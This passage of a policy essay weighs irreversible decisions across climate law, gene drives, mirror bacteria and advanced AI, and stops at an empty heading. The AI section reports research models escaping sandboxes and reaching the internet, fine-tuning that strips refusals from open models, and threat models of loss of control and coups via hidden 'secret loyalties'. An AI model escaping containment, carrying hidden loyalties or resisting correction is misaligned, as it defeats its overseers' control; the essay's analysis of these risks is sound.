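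The Constitutional Court avoided the puzzle by relying on people who were already alive. A complainant who was 15 in 2021 will be 25 in 2031, and she is the same person whether parliament allows 6 gigatonnes or 4. The judges said that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights, and that although the state has a general duty to protect future generations, no individual can enforce it. Relying on living people makes the argument more secure, but it then covers only roughly the lifetimes of today's children, while much of the CO2 will stay in the air for far longer.

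For the period after that, a defender needs some other basis for the duty. Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that we can know that future people will have interests without knowing who they will be. A man who buries a time bomb under a school wrongs the children it injures, even if none of them had been born when he buried it. The bomb is an easy case, however, because it need not affect which children are born.

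A better reply to Parfit's puzzle is that some complaints don't depend on a comparison with another life. A child born into slavery may owe her existence to the slave traders who brought her parents together. She still has a complaint against the people who keep her as a slave, because nobody may treat a person that way. Similarly, the girl of 2130 might complain that she lacks clean water or a safe place to live, if everyone has a right to these things. This reply covers serious deprivation, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with leaving her a comfortable life that is poorer than it could have been. Parfit thought that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. On that view, present people have a reason to avoid the outcome, though perhaps not a duty to her.

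### Power that runs one way

Complaints about slavery concern power as well as deprivation. Power is central to the idea of freedom as non-domination, developed by Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers. Future people lack this freedom, like the villagers who depend on the landowner's wood. People alive now can exhaust a carbon budget or destroy a species, while those who will live with the result can't vote, sue, bargain or threaten to do the same in return. The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith has argued that we should therefore understand climate change as earlier generations dominating later ones.

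The republican view adds a duty to the court's argument. If freedom meant only having many options, a generous generation that happened to emit little would have done all it should. On the republican view, its successors would still depend on its goodwill, so present people also owe them institutions that would stop a less generous generation. The German Federal Constitutional Court justified Article 20a in much the same way. It said that politicians think in terms of the next election and future generations have no voice in today's debates, so the constitution has to limit what a majority may decide.

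Critics can reply that nobody could end this kind of power. Any generation that can build and burn can also harm its successors, and no court can give the unborn a vote. If domination is unavoidable, it seems odd to call it an injustice. But checks can still make this power less arbitrary. A parliament that has to publish a plan, defend it against expert advice and answer complaints from 15-year-olds has less arbitrary power over the future than one that has to do none of these.

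Judges who speak for future people aren't accountable to them, and could use their name to impose their own preferences on the living. This is a reason for courts to require a plan but leave its content to parliament, as the German judges did. In a circular to its supporters, Greenpeace, one of the complainants against the 2024 amendment, argues that preserving future politicians' freedom to choose also protects democracy, since they could otherwise do little except manage disasters. That is a fair argument for keeping options open, but it gives no reason to prefer one way of cutting emissions to another.

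### The Inter-American Court's absolute ban

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has gone much further. In January 2023 Chile and Colombia asked it what international law requires of states in the climate emergency, and it published its answer, Advisory Opinion 32/25, in July 2025. A majority of the judges declared that the ban on causing massive and irreversible damage to the climate and the environment is a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*. Such a norm binds all states, even if they agree otherwise by treaty. The usual examples are the bans on genocide, slavery and torture. No international court had explicitly recognised an environmental norm of this kind before, according to Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025).

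The majority relied on the principle of effectiveness, under which judges read legal duties so that they achieve their purpose. Human rights are of little use on a planet that no longer supports human life, so the law has to protect the conditions on which that life depends. Explaining the idea at the publication, the court's president, Nancy Hernández López, said that massive and irreversible harm changes the conditions for healthy life so much that it has "consequences of existential proportions" and calls for a universal response (Euronews, 2025).

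Unlike the German argument, this one treats a habitable planet as a precondition of all rights, much as Mill treated liberty as a precondition of the choices liberty protects. It therefore covers the Bangladeshi farmer as well as the German commuter, and it does not depend on who will be born. It does not involve dividing a budget or comparing one generation's freedom with another's.

The argument is most convincing for damage that would threaten human life in general. It is weaker for lesser permanent losses, because people can still enjoy their rights after a beetle species goes extinct. The word "massive" is meant to mark this difference, but somebody still has to decide how much damage is massive. That decision matters more here than in Germany, because judges can't weigh a peremptory norm against other interests once it applies. The Center for Justice and International Law, a human rights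 organisation that submitted five briefs in the proceedings, explains in *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Climate Emergency* that the ban has no exceptions. On its reading, a state may not justify any policy that it knows, or ought to know, will cause emissions with potentially irreversible consequences. Taken literally, this would forbid almost everything, since practically all CO2 emissions have lasting effects. It also wouldn't help a state choose between two options that both do permanent damage, as when a country can close its coal-fired power stations only by flooding a valley.

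The opinion's heightened duty of due diligence is easier to apply. The court held that states must act with more care and ambition where harm may be grave, widespread and irreversible. They must also base their measures on the best available science and consider which people are most exposed. This resembles the German "special duty of care", but the Inter-American judges tied it to a wider set of obligations, including regulating companies and cooperating with poorer countries.

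The opinion has limited legal force. Three of the court's seven judges did not join the finding on *jus cogens*. I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* notes that the judges also disagreed about recognising nature as a subject of rights. An advisory opinion does not settle a dispute or order anyone to act. CEJIL argues that this one still has legal effects for every member of the Organization of American States, including those that never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. It is probably most useful to national judges and campaigners, who can cite it as an authoritative reading of states' existing duties.

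A June 2026 Verfassungsblog commentary calls the *jus cogens* finding the opinion's "most legally audacious" step in terms of the sources of law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory (*jus cogens*) only if the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises it as one. A regional court can report that acceptance but cannot create it, and many governments still license new coal mines and oil fields. Defenders of the finding can answer that states also tolerated torture while agreeing that the law forbade it, so bad practice does not disprove a norm. But that answer requires evidence that states accept the ban as law. An argument from effectiveness shows only that states would have good reason to accept it.

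Verfassungsblog's *From Awas Tingni to Advisory Opinion 32/25* (2026) is more favourable and describes the court's findings as structural shifts in international environmental law. If states come to accept the ban, it will bind later generations more firmly than anything in the German order, since only another peremptory norm could replace it. Paine's principle partly supports even a ban this binding, because if every generation is to be as free as those before it, none may destroy the conditions people need to act at all. But the principle supports only a narrow ban. A later generation might have good reasons to alter the climate permanently, such as undoing damage it inherited, and it should be free to decide that without first overturning a rule made before it was born.

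## Technologies that cannot be recalled

A rule against massive and irreversible damage is easiest to follow when people know which activities would cause it. With a new technology, they often find out only after it is in wide use. The British sociologist David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*.

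Leaded petrol is an example. American companies began selling it in 1923. Some doctors objected at once, but nobody could measure what small amounts of lead would do to millions of people. By the time researchers found that lead damaged children's brains, carmakers had built engines around the fuel. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, did not stop until 2021. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog on technology policy, adds that people quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones, while governments adapt slowly. If so, a technology may be easy to control only for a short time.

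Collingridge's dilemma weakens the advice to wait until more is known, because people learn little by waiting when most of the learning comes from use. For example, people could not have learned how leaded petrol affects a city while it stayed in the refinery.

Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that are easy to correct. He thought planners should choose systems they can control and keep alternatives available. This costs more, because a country that maintains several ways of generating electricity has to pay for all of them.

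*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's problem is not a true dilemma. One reason to agree is that knowledge of a technology and control over it need not change together. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, considers the conditions for each separately. A company that tests a medicine on 1,000 volunteers learns a lot about it while the medicine is still easy to withdraw. People need steps like this, which let them learn about a technology without committing to it.

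A small trial can't always be undone, because something that reproduces may spread beyond where people put it. In the example of the oil-eating bacterium, a staged test gained 70 if the bacterium was benign and lost 50 if it was harmful, while releasing a harmful one lost 1,000. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bacterium is harmful, and that a harmful one could escape from the test and do the full damage. The test is still better than a ban if the chance of escape is below 61%. If an escape would mean a loss of 100,000, the chance must be below about 0.6%. The case for a trial therefore depends more on people being able to stop it when the possible loss is larger.

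### Gene drives against malaria

An animal normally passes a particular copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to reach almost all of them, so that it spreads through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, or to stop them from transmitting it. The mosquitoes would spread the change themselves, without clinics, roads or yearly funding, which would be a great advantage in poor regions. For the same reason, they would carry it across borders, and nobody may be able to recall it.

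Holding back also leads to deaths, which are irreversible too. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* cites World Health Organization figures for 2024 of 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths, or about 1,670 deaths a day, with the heaviest burden in Africa. These deaths happened despite existing bed nets, drugs and vaccines, which more money would bring to more people.

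Invented figures can show how a regulator might compare the two losses. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a gene drive would work, and that a working one would prevent a fifth of malaria deaths. If deaths stay at the 2024 level, each year of delay would result in an average of 36,600 additional deaths. Now suppose that two more years of testing would lower the chance of a permanent mistake from 5% to 1%. The delay would result in 73,200 additional deaths, so the testing is worthwhile only if the mistake would be worse than 1.83 million deaths. A mistake of that size is conceivable. For example, if a drive suppressed malaria for 15 years and then failed, the disease could return among people who had lost their immunity. The same calculation is also a reason to avoid tests that would take years and reveal little.

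The World Health Organization recommends testing modified mosquitoes in stages, from the laboratory to confined trials and then to limited releases. As an early step, the research consortium Target Malaria released sterile modified males without a gene drive in a village in Burkina Faso in 2019. Scientists in Uganda are now studying another line without a drive under controlled conditions. This line produces more males, which do not transmit malaria. Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito, but Target Malaria hopes to hold field trials by 2030.

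Staged testing suits this case because people can learn a lot before they commit. They can watch caged mosquitoes for many generations and study which animals feed on wild ones. But a cage can't reproduce the conditions of a whole continent, and somebody will eventually have to make the first open release. If the drive can spread without limit, that trial may become the full release. Researchers could make this step smaller by using drives designed to die out after some generations. Such drives would need repeated releases and cost more, as Collingridge's flexible options usually do.

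The communities where people now die of malaria would also bear any harm from the mosquitoes, so they have a stronger claim to decide than campaigners or donors in Europe. In May 2026 about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra for a workshop on regulation. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, argues that African countries should own the data and make the final decision. He also asks who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release.

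Burkina Faso's government suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria replied that its team had complied with national law since 2012.

### Votes on a moratorium

Campaigners have sought an international moratorium, or temporary ban, on gene drives for a decade. In 2016 they asked governments at a meeting of the United Nations Convention on Biological Diversity to freeze field trials and some laboratory research. The governments refused. *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* (Scientific American) reports that the malaria researcher Andrea Crisanti was relieved, because he had feared a moratorium's effect on research. In 2018 the parties to the convention called for a precautionary approach, which groups seeking a moratorium welcomed (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018).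 In 2024 the parties to the convention's biosafety protocol welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives case by case.

The closest vote came in October 2025, at the Abu Dhabi congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and indigenous peoples' organisations. A version of the motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), asked members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that can reproduce and spread, including those with gene drives. The motion failed by one vote, according to GMWatch (2025), which opposes genetic engineering. Members instead adopted what IUCN (2025) describes as the first global policy on synthetic biology and nature conservation. Revive & Restore, which promotes biotechnology in conservation, puts the majority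 for that policy at 88%. Neither vote could bind governments.

In 2026 the dispute returned to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Its August draft, *Synthetic biology* (2026), contained many square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators had not agreed on. They disagreed over whether to "remind" or "urge" countries to take a precautionary approach, and whether to also call that approach "science-based". Third World Network, a critic of the technology, complained that commercial interests were promoting unverified benefits. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* stressed the importance of judging each application separately, which could allow its own work to proceed.

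The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Yerevan in October. They normally decide by consensus, so they negotiated a text instead of voting as the IUCN did. The Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that they adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms.

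The scope of a moratorium matters more than whether people call it precautionary. Since nobody expects to be ready for a field trial much before 2030, a moratorium on open releases that ended before then might cause few deaths, unless it drove away funders and staff. A moratorium on laboratory work would stop the research that could show whether a release is safe.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of them. Immune systems, natural predators and most medicines depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to act on a mirror bacterium. It could then infect people, animals and plants and spread unchecked.

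In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, and published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field until their analysis changed their minds. Their warning is more credible because they were arguing against work they had wanted to do. The group estimated that scientists were at least a decade away from being able to make a mirror bacterium.

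People would give up only modest benefits by not creating mirror bacteria. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly and the immune system tends to ignore them. Chemists can make many of these molecules without a living mirror cell, and the scientists wanted that work to continue, though a mirror bacterium might make some of them more cheaply. No one has identified a need for mirror bacteria comparable to the need for new ways to fight malaria, which still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year despite existing tools.

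Staged testing also works badly here. Experiments on separate molecules do not carry the same risk, because molecules cannot reproduce, but the next important step is making the organism itself. Tests in a sealed laboratory could not show how it would behave in soil or the sea, and one accident might be enough to release it. *Mirror Life*, by the American research institute RAND, points out that even without an accident, the knowledge of how to make the organism could spread quickly. It concludes that watching the technology and managing harms as they appear will not work, and that prevention is the only reliable defence.

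The evidence for this is indirect, because no one has observed how a complete mirror organism behaves. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports British scientific advisers' doubts that reversed molecules, which might help a bacterium evade immunity, would leave it as able to infect ordinary cells. This uncertainty would be a serious objection to renouncing mirror bacteria if doing so meant giving up a great deal. If a disaster would be a million times as bad as renunciation, renunciation is the better choice whenever the chance of disaster is above about one in a million. The scientists have described a credible mechanism for the disaster, so this argument doesn't rely on the kind of invented worst case that maximin allows.

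The duty of care is the same for gene drives and mirror bacteria, but the two differ in how much would be lost by waiting and in the chance to learn safely. The duty therefore leads to testing gene drives in stages, but to not making mirror bacteria at least until there is convincing evidence that they would be safe.

*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford et al., 2026) reported in July that governments had not yet set out any policy on mirror life. The same month, RAND researchers proposed that the United States first seek an understanding with China. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, they reasoned that secrecy would fail because the materials and skills exist in many countries, and that a pact among allies alone might start the race it was meant to prevent.

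In 2026, according to KZ24, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also warned of a possible catastrophe, and specialists met in Singapore that September. РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя* says that US government papers on dangerous research now mention mirror organisms and that restrictions may follow, but this is unconfirmed.

Any law would also have to define where the forbidden work begins. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor. Drawing the line too early will stop useful work on drugs, but if lawmakers draw it just before the finished organism, a laboratory could lawfully complete nearly all the steps. The ban would then work only if whoever was closest to making the organism chose to stop.

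### A moratorium that ended

Scientists have postponed risky research before. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment that might create dangerous microbes, and to think carefully before doing a third. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

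The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated danger. The least risky experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants recommended against a few experiments altogether. The American National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as laboratories gained experience and the feared harm did not occur.

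Several features made this restraint easy to lift. It covered only a few experiments, so researchers could keep learning from the rest. In their letter, Berg and his colleagues had also called for an international meeting, where the pause could be reviewed. Graded containment then replaced the choice between allowing all the experiments and allowing none, and officials could move one type of experiment to a lower grade without reopening the whole dispute. The weakened bacteria also gave researchers a practical problem to solve if they wanted to do more.

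Much of the reassuring knowledge came from work done in contained laboratories after the pause. Asilomar is therefore better evidence for careful, limited use than for waiting. It is a good model for gene-drive research, which can begin in cages, but a poor one for mirror bacteria, where containment would have to work the first time. The risks were also easier to manage because they came from research, and in 1974 a few hundred specialists in known laboratories did nearly all the relevant work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* seems to count risks from research itself among the easier ones to manage, and diffuse, loosely defined capabilities among the harder ones.

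Critics have objected mainly to what the conference left out. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, although the Soviet Union was then secretly building a weapons programme that would use the new techniques. Participants spent little time on commercial use or on the deliberate release of modified organisms, which later caused most of the public conflict. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and asked a panel of ordinary residents to study it. After hearing both sides for months, the panel recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards, which showed that the public could be included without a permanent ban.

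Others thought the scientists had been too cautious. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard it as a mistake. But the absence of accidents doesn't show who was right, because the work might have been harmless all along or the safeguards might have prevented harm. Seven months was a short delay for working out how to proceed when nobody could yet tell whether the work was dangerous.

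### Innovation without permission

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies without prior approval, unless somebody makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He thinks society can deal with other problems as they arise. His favourite example is the internet, where nobody had to prove in advance that online shops or video sites would be safe. He warns that governments will prevent the greatest benefits of new technology if they base policy on worst-case scenarios.

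The philosopher Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. It asks decision-makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harm and to keep restrictions in proportion to the likely danger. It also places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology.

Both writers make a good point about Collingridge's dilemma. If people learn most of what they know about a technology by using it, nobody can meet a rule that requires proof of safety before use. Both also point out that some losses are hard to see. A family can name the drug that killed their daughter, but rarely the undeveloped drug that would have saved her, so officials have more reason to fear blame for a bad approval than for a bad refusal. Any sensible version of precaution should count lost opportunities, as More demands and as minimax regret does.

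The weak point is the plan to deal with problems later, because people may no longer be able to. Nobody could recall an organism that had spread through the sea as easily as a company can change a website. Thierer accepts this in part, since he allows restrictions in advance when the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. He and a moderate defender of precaution therefore disagree mostly about how much evidence should trigger a restriction. Requiring proof that harm is likely would be too strict for mirror bacteria, because only someone who had already made them could provide it.

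Freedom to act on one's own judgement is also riskier when a single mistake affects everyone. Suppose 20 laboratories could each make a dangerous organism, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the organism safe. If each laboratory may decide for itself, the chance that at least one will make it is about 64%.

It also matters who bears the loss from delay. When a regulator delays a new phone, its maker loses sales and customers keep their old phones for another year, and money can make up for most of that. When a regulator delays a malaria treatment that works, children who had no part in the decision die, and their parents have as strong a complaint as the victims of a reckless release. Here Thierer and More are right that a restriction must be justified to the people it harms. But that argument is theirs to make, and a company can't use it to defend a product that would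 mostly benefit its shareholders. The argument also doesn't support releasing gene-drive mosquitoes over the objections of villagers who face both the malaria and the mosquitoes.

### Whether bans are as hard to reverse as releases

Defenders of free innovation may reply that bans are permanent in practice. A ban creates officials and campaigners who want to keep it, while the researchers who could have shown it to be mistaken find other work. If Burkina Faso allows Target Malaria to resume, the project will have to rebuild a team that had worked there since 2012 and regain the trust of local villages. Lifting the ban also could not undo any malaria deaths that the work would have prevented in the meantime.

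Still, one country's ban leaves other countries free to continue, as scientists in Uganda did after Burkina Faso stopped. Their work may then produce evidence that leads the first country to reconsider. If somebody had released a mosquito with an unlimited gene drive in Burkina Faso, however, it could have spread to Ghana or Mali without either country's agreement. A worldwide ban would lose some of the advantage of a national one, because no country could then show the others that they were wrong. That is a reason to keep worldwide bans for cases in which one country's mistake would harm all the others.

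Lawmakers can also make a ban easier to lift by stating in advance what evidence would end it and who will judge that evidence, and by protecting the research that might supply it. More similarly asks for a date on which decision-makers must review a restriction.

If nobody can agree on that date, the default should depend on which mistake would be worse. A moratorium on gene-drive releases should lapse after a few years unless governments give reasons to renew it, because each year of a mistaken moratorium means deaths that releases could have prevented. After it lapsed, each release would still have to pass the ordinary tests and have the consent of the countries concerned. A ban on mirror bacteria should continue until there is convincing evidence of safety, because people lose little if it lasts too long. Studies of mirror molecules may provide some of that evidence. If the rest could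 come only from a living mirror bacterium, the ban would be permanent in practice, and its supporters should defend it as a permanent ban.

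## Artificial intelligence: release, delay and permanent control

People might lose a great deal by waiting for advanced AI, as with gene drives, but some mistakes with it might leave nobody able to correct them, as with mirror bacteria. The dispute is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do almost any intellectual task as well as a skilled person, and superintelligence, which would do such tasks far better than anyone.

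Writers on AI use "irreversible" for at least three events: publishing a model's weights, losing control of a system more capable than its makers, and locking in one set of values or rulers. These would be permanent for different reasons, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training produces and the model needs to run. A company that keeps them on its own computers can change the model, switch it off or watch for misuse. Once the company publishes them, anyone can download a copy, and nobody seriously disputes that the company cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

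Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can train a published model further and remove that protection. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes a study in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt made an open model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic virus, for a few hundred dollars. Nielsen also cites Evo 2, a model of genomes. Its makers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but they published the model and its training code, so others could probably add that knowledge.

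It is less certain that the resulting harm is permanent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes a test of the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 from October 2026. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Updating the browser ends that danger, whereas no comparable update exists for people who have caught a new biological virus. But a browser update can't restore the privacy of someone whose files a thief has already copied.

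### How long to wait before publishing

The two-period calculation for the valley can be adapted to publishing an AI model. Suppose that publishing now gains 20, through cheaper products and faster research. Publication will later turn out to be worth either +50, with a probability of 80%, or −300, with a probability of 20%. The later average is −20, so publishing now is worth 0 on average. A company that waits to learn which value is correct, and publishes only if it is +50, has an 80% chance of gaining 50, which is worth 40 on average.

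Nobody else could develop the valley, but a rival may publish an equivalent model while the company waits. Let q be the probability that this happens. If it does, the later consequences follow anyway, with an average value of −20, and the company misses the early gain. Waiting is therefore worth 40(1 − q) − 20q, or 40 − 60q.

| Chance that a rival publishes (q) | Publish now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
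| 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 20 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 | −14 |

Waiting stops being worthwhile when q reaches two-thirds. How soon that happens depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. If the lag were always four months, q would jump from 0 to 1 at that point. If equivalent models instead appeared at random, after four months on average, q would be 1 − e^(−t/4) after t months and would reach two-thirds after about 4.4 months. On either assumption, it is worthwhile for a company with one of the best models to wait for up to about four months.

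The window may be longer for the capabilities that matter most. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. An overall score is also a poor measure of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The four months are therefore a rough guide to how quickly a company must learn something useful, but a two-year study is unlikely to help it decide.

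The threshold also depends on who receives the early gain. If the 20 is a benefit to the public, and a rival's model would supply it just as early, the public loses nothing when the rival publishes first. Waiting is then worth 40(1 − q), which is never worse than publishing. But a company that ignores other people's losses, like the valley's private owner, values publishing now at 60 and won't wait even without rivals.

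Companies can also create the danger they cite as a reason to hurry. If three rivals each have an independent 31% chance of publishing, q is about two-thirds, and a fourth company may publish because it expects one of them to. A binding agreement among all four not to publish until they had finished testing would reduce q to 0 and make waiting worth 40 again.

Meanwhile the company can let people use the model on its own servers, and it can end that access at any time. Collingridge recommended this sort of correctable step. Use on the company's servers won't show what people could do with the safeguards removed, so the company would have to test that separately.

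### Losing control of a system

A loss of control would be permanent if a system could stop people from correcting it or switching it off, perhaps by copying itself to computers they could not reach. Because the system would have to keep resisting everyone who tried to regain control, the worry is mostly about systems more capable than their makers. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, attributes the danger to a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He argues that people can't control something they can neither understand nor predict, and that such a system would be more like a second intelligent species than a tool.

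AI systems have already escaped some of their restraints. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company contained the incident, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, separately found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored.

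These cases are good evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently, because each time people found the problem and were able to respond. No one could observe a permanent loss of control and then decide to prevent it, so the evidence will stay indirect, as it does for mirror bacteria. The mechanism is credible enough to take seriously, but no one has a well-founded estimate of how likely it is. Nielsen, who finds the danger plausible, says well-informed people disagree intensely about it.

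### Lock-in of values or rulers

Lock-in could happen even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

They begin with the reasons past governments did not last. Foreign armies invaded, rulers died and left successors with other ideas, new technologies favoured new values, and soldiers or officials joined rebellions. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. A world government staffed by loyal AI systems would have no foreign rival, need no human successor and not depend on soldiers' willingness to obey.

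Such a government would also have to preserve its goals exactly. Computers can do this by storing several copies and going by the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of containing a given error, the chance that at least two contain it is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that at least three contain it is about 0.001%. An AI system's goals might still drift as it learned, so the government could restart an unaltered earlier version and ask it to judge difficult cases.

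Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing goals and defending the institution solid. They are less sure that people can give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals stable. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely, and their main case assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis suggesting that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if he didn't age. Death may therefore explain less of the turnover of rulers than one would expect.

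Later writers have asked whether a small group could seize power without such an agreement. *Here Are The Pathways* describes AI-enabled coups, including ones that rely on "secret loyalties", which are hidden goals that make a system favour particular people. It recommends audits to detect these loyalties, but says there has been little empirical work on the threat. The evidence for permanent lock-in is therefore mostly theoretical, although surveillance and coups are themselves familiar.

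A regime could also become permanent gradually. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it might first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to make itself last for centuries. There might never be an obvious last chance to object. They add that some stability could be good, for example if it protected basic rights and allowed change only by democratic vote.

A more obedient AI system is less likely to escape its owners' control, but it gives more power to whoever issues the orders. Research that lowers the risk of losing control may therefore make lock-in easier, unless other people can check what the owners do.

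### The case for delay

Aguirre wants governments to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence. They would cap the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI systems, and make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous ones. Companies would instead build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable but lacks the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He accepts that people may one day choose to build more independent systems, but thinks humanity as a whole should make such an irreversible decision deliberately, after learning how to do so safely.

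In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Bostrom reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computers that support it and research into better algorithms. He adds that their proposed treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

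Nielsen worries less about a system that disobeys than about what an obedient one might discover. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would quickly uncover many such dangers, including some that are cheap to exploit and hard to defend against. Defences spread only as fast as institutions can put them in place. Fire safety, for example, relies on building codes, materials and alarms, on which Americans spent more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Nielsen asks for more work on defences and does not propose a particular pause, but his argument is a reason to slow down until those defences exist.

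### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom replies that about 170,000 people already die each day, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, likewise argues that a government that forcibly delays medical progress harms the people who die in the meantime. He accepts that his case for speed depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

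Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everybody at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

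which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

He does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, because people could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In his timing model, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year until the launch. Suppose launching now has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and another year of work would lower this to 15%. Waiting is then better, because a person alive today has an 80% chance of benefiting from an immediate launch and about an 83% chance (0.975 × 85%) of benefiting from a launch a year later. But if the year lowers the risk only from 5% to 4%, launching now is better, because waiting reduces the person's chance of benefiting from 95% to 93.6%.

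The model's constant death rate overstates the harm of short delays. The world's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of its 8.2 billion people, less than a third of the model's 2.5%. At the actual rate, waiting a year to reduce the risk from 5% to 4% gives people a 95.3% chance of benefiting, slightly more than the 95% from launching now. Assuming a constant rate matters less over several decades, as people who are now young grow old.

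Bostrom then adds other considerations, such as a preference for earlier benefits and the idea that a person's thousandth year is worth less to them than their fiftieth. In many of his scenarios the best delay is a few years at most. It is longest when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress, because fast progress soon makes a launch safe enough and very slow progress makes waiting useless. He often finds it best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. If tests are possible during the pause, the decision to launch should depend on their results rather than on a date fixed beforehand.

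In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that the calculation leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would still quote it in favour of speed. The reply was that the paper examines one part of a more complicated moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he worries more about AI killing him before he is 65 than about missing its benefits.

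### Risk, learning and time

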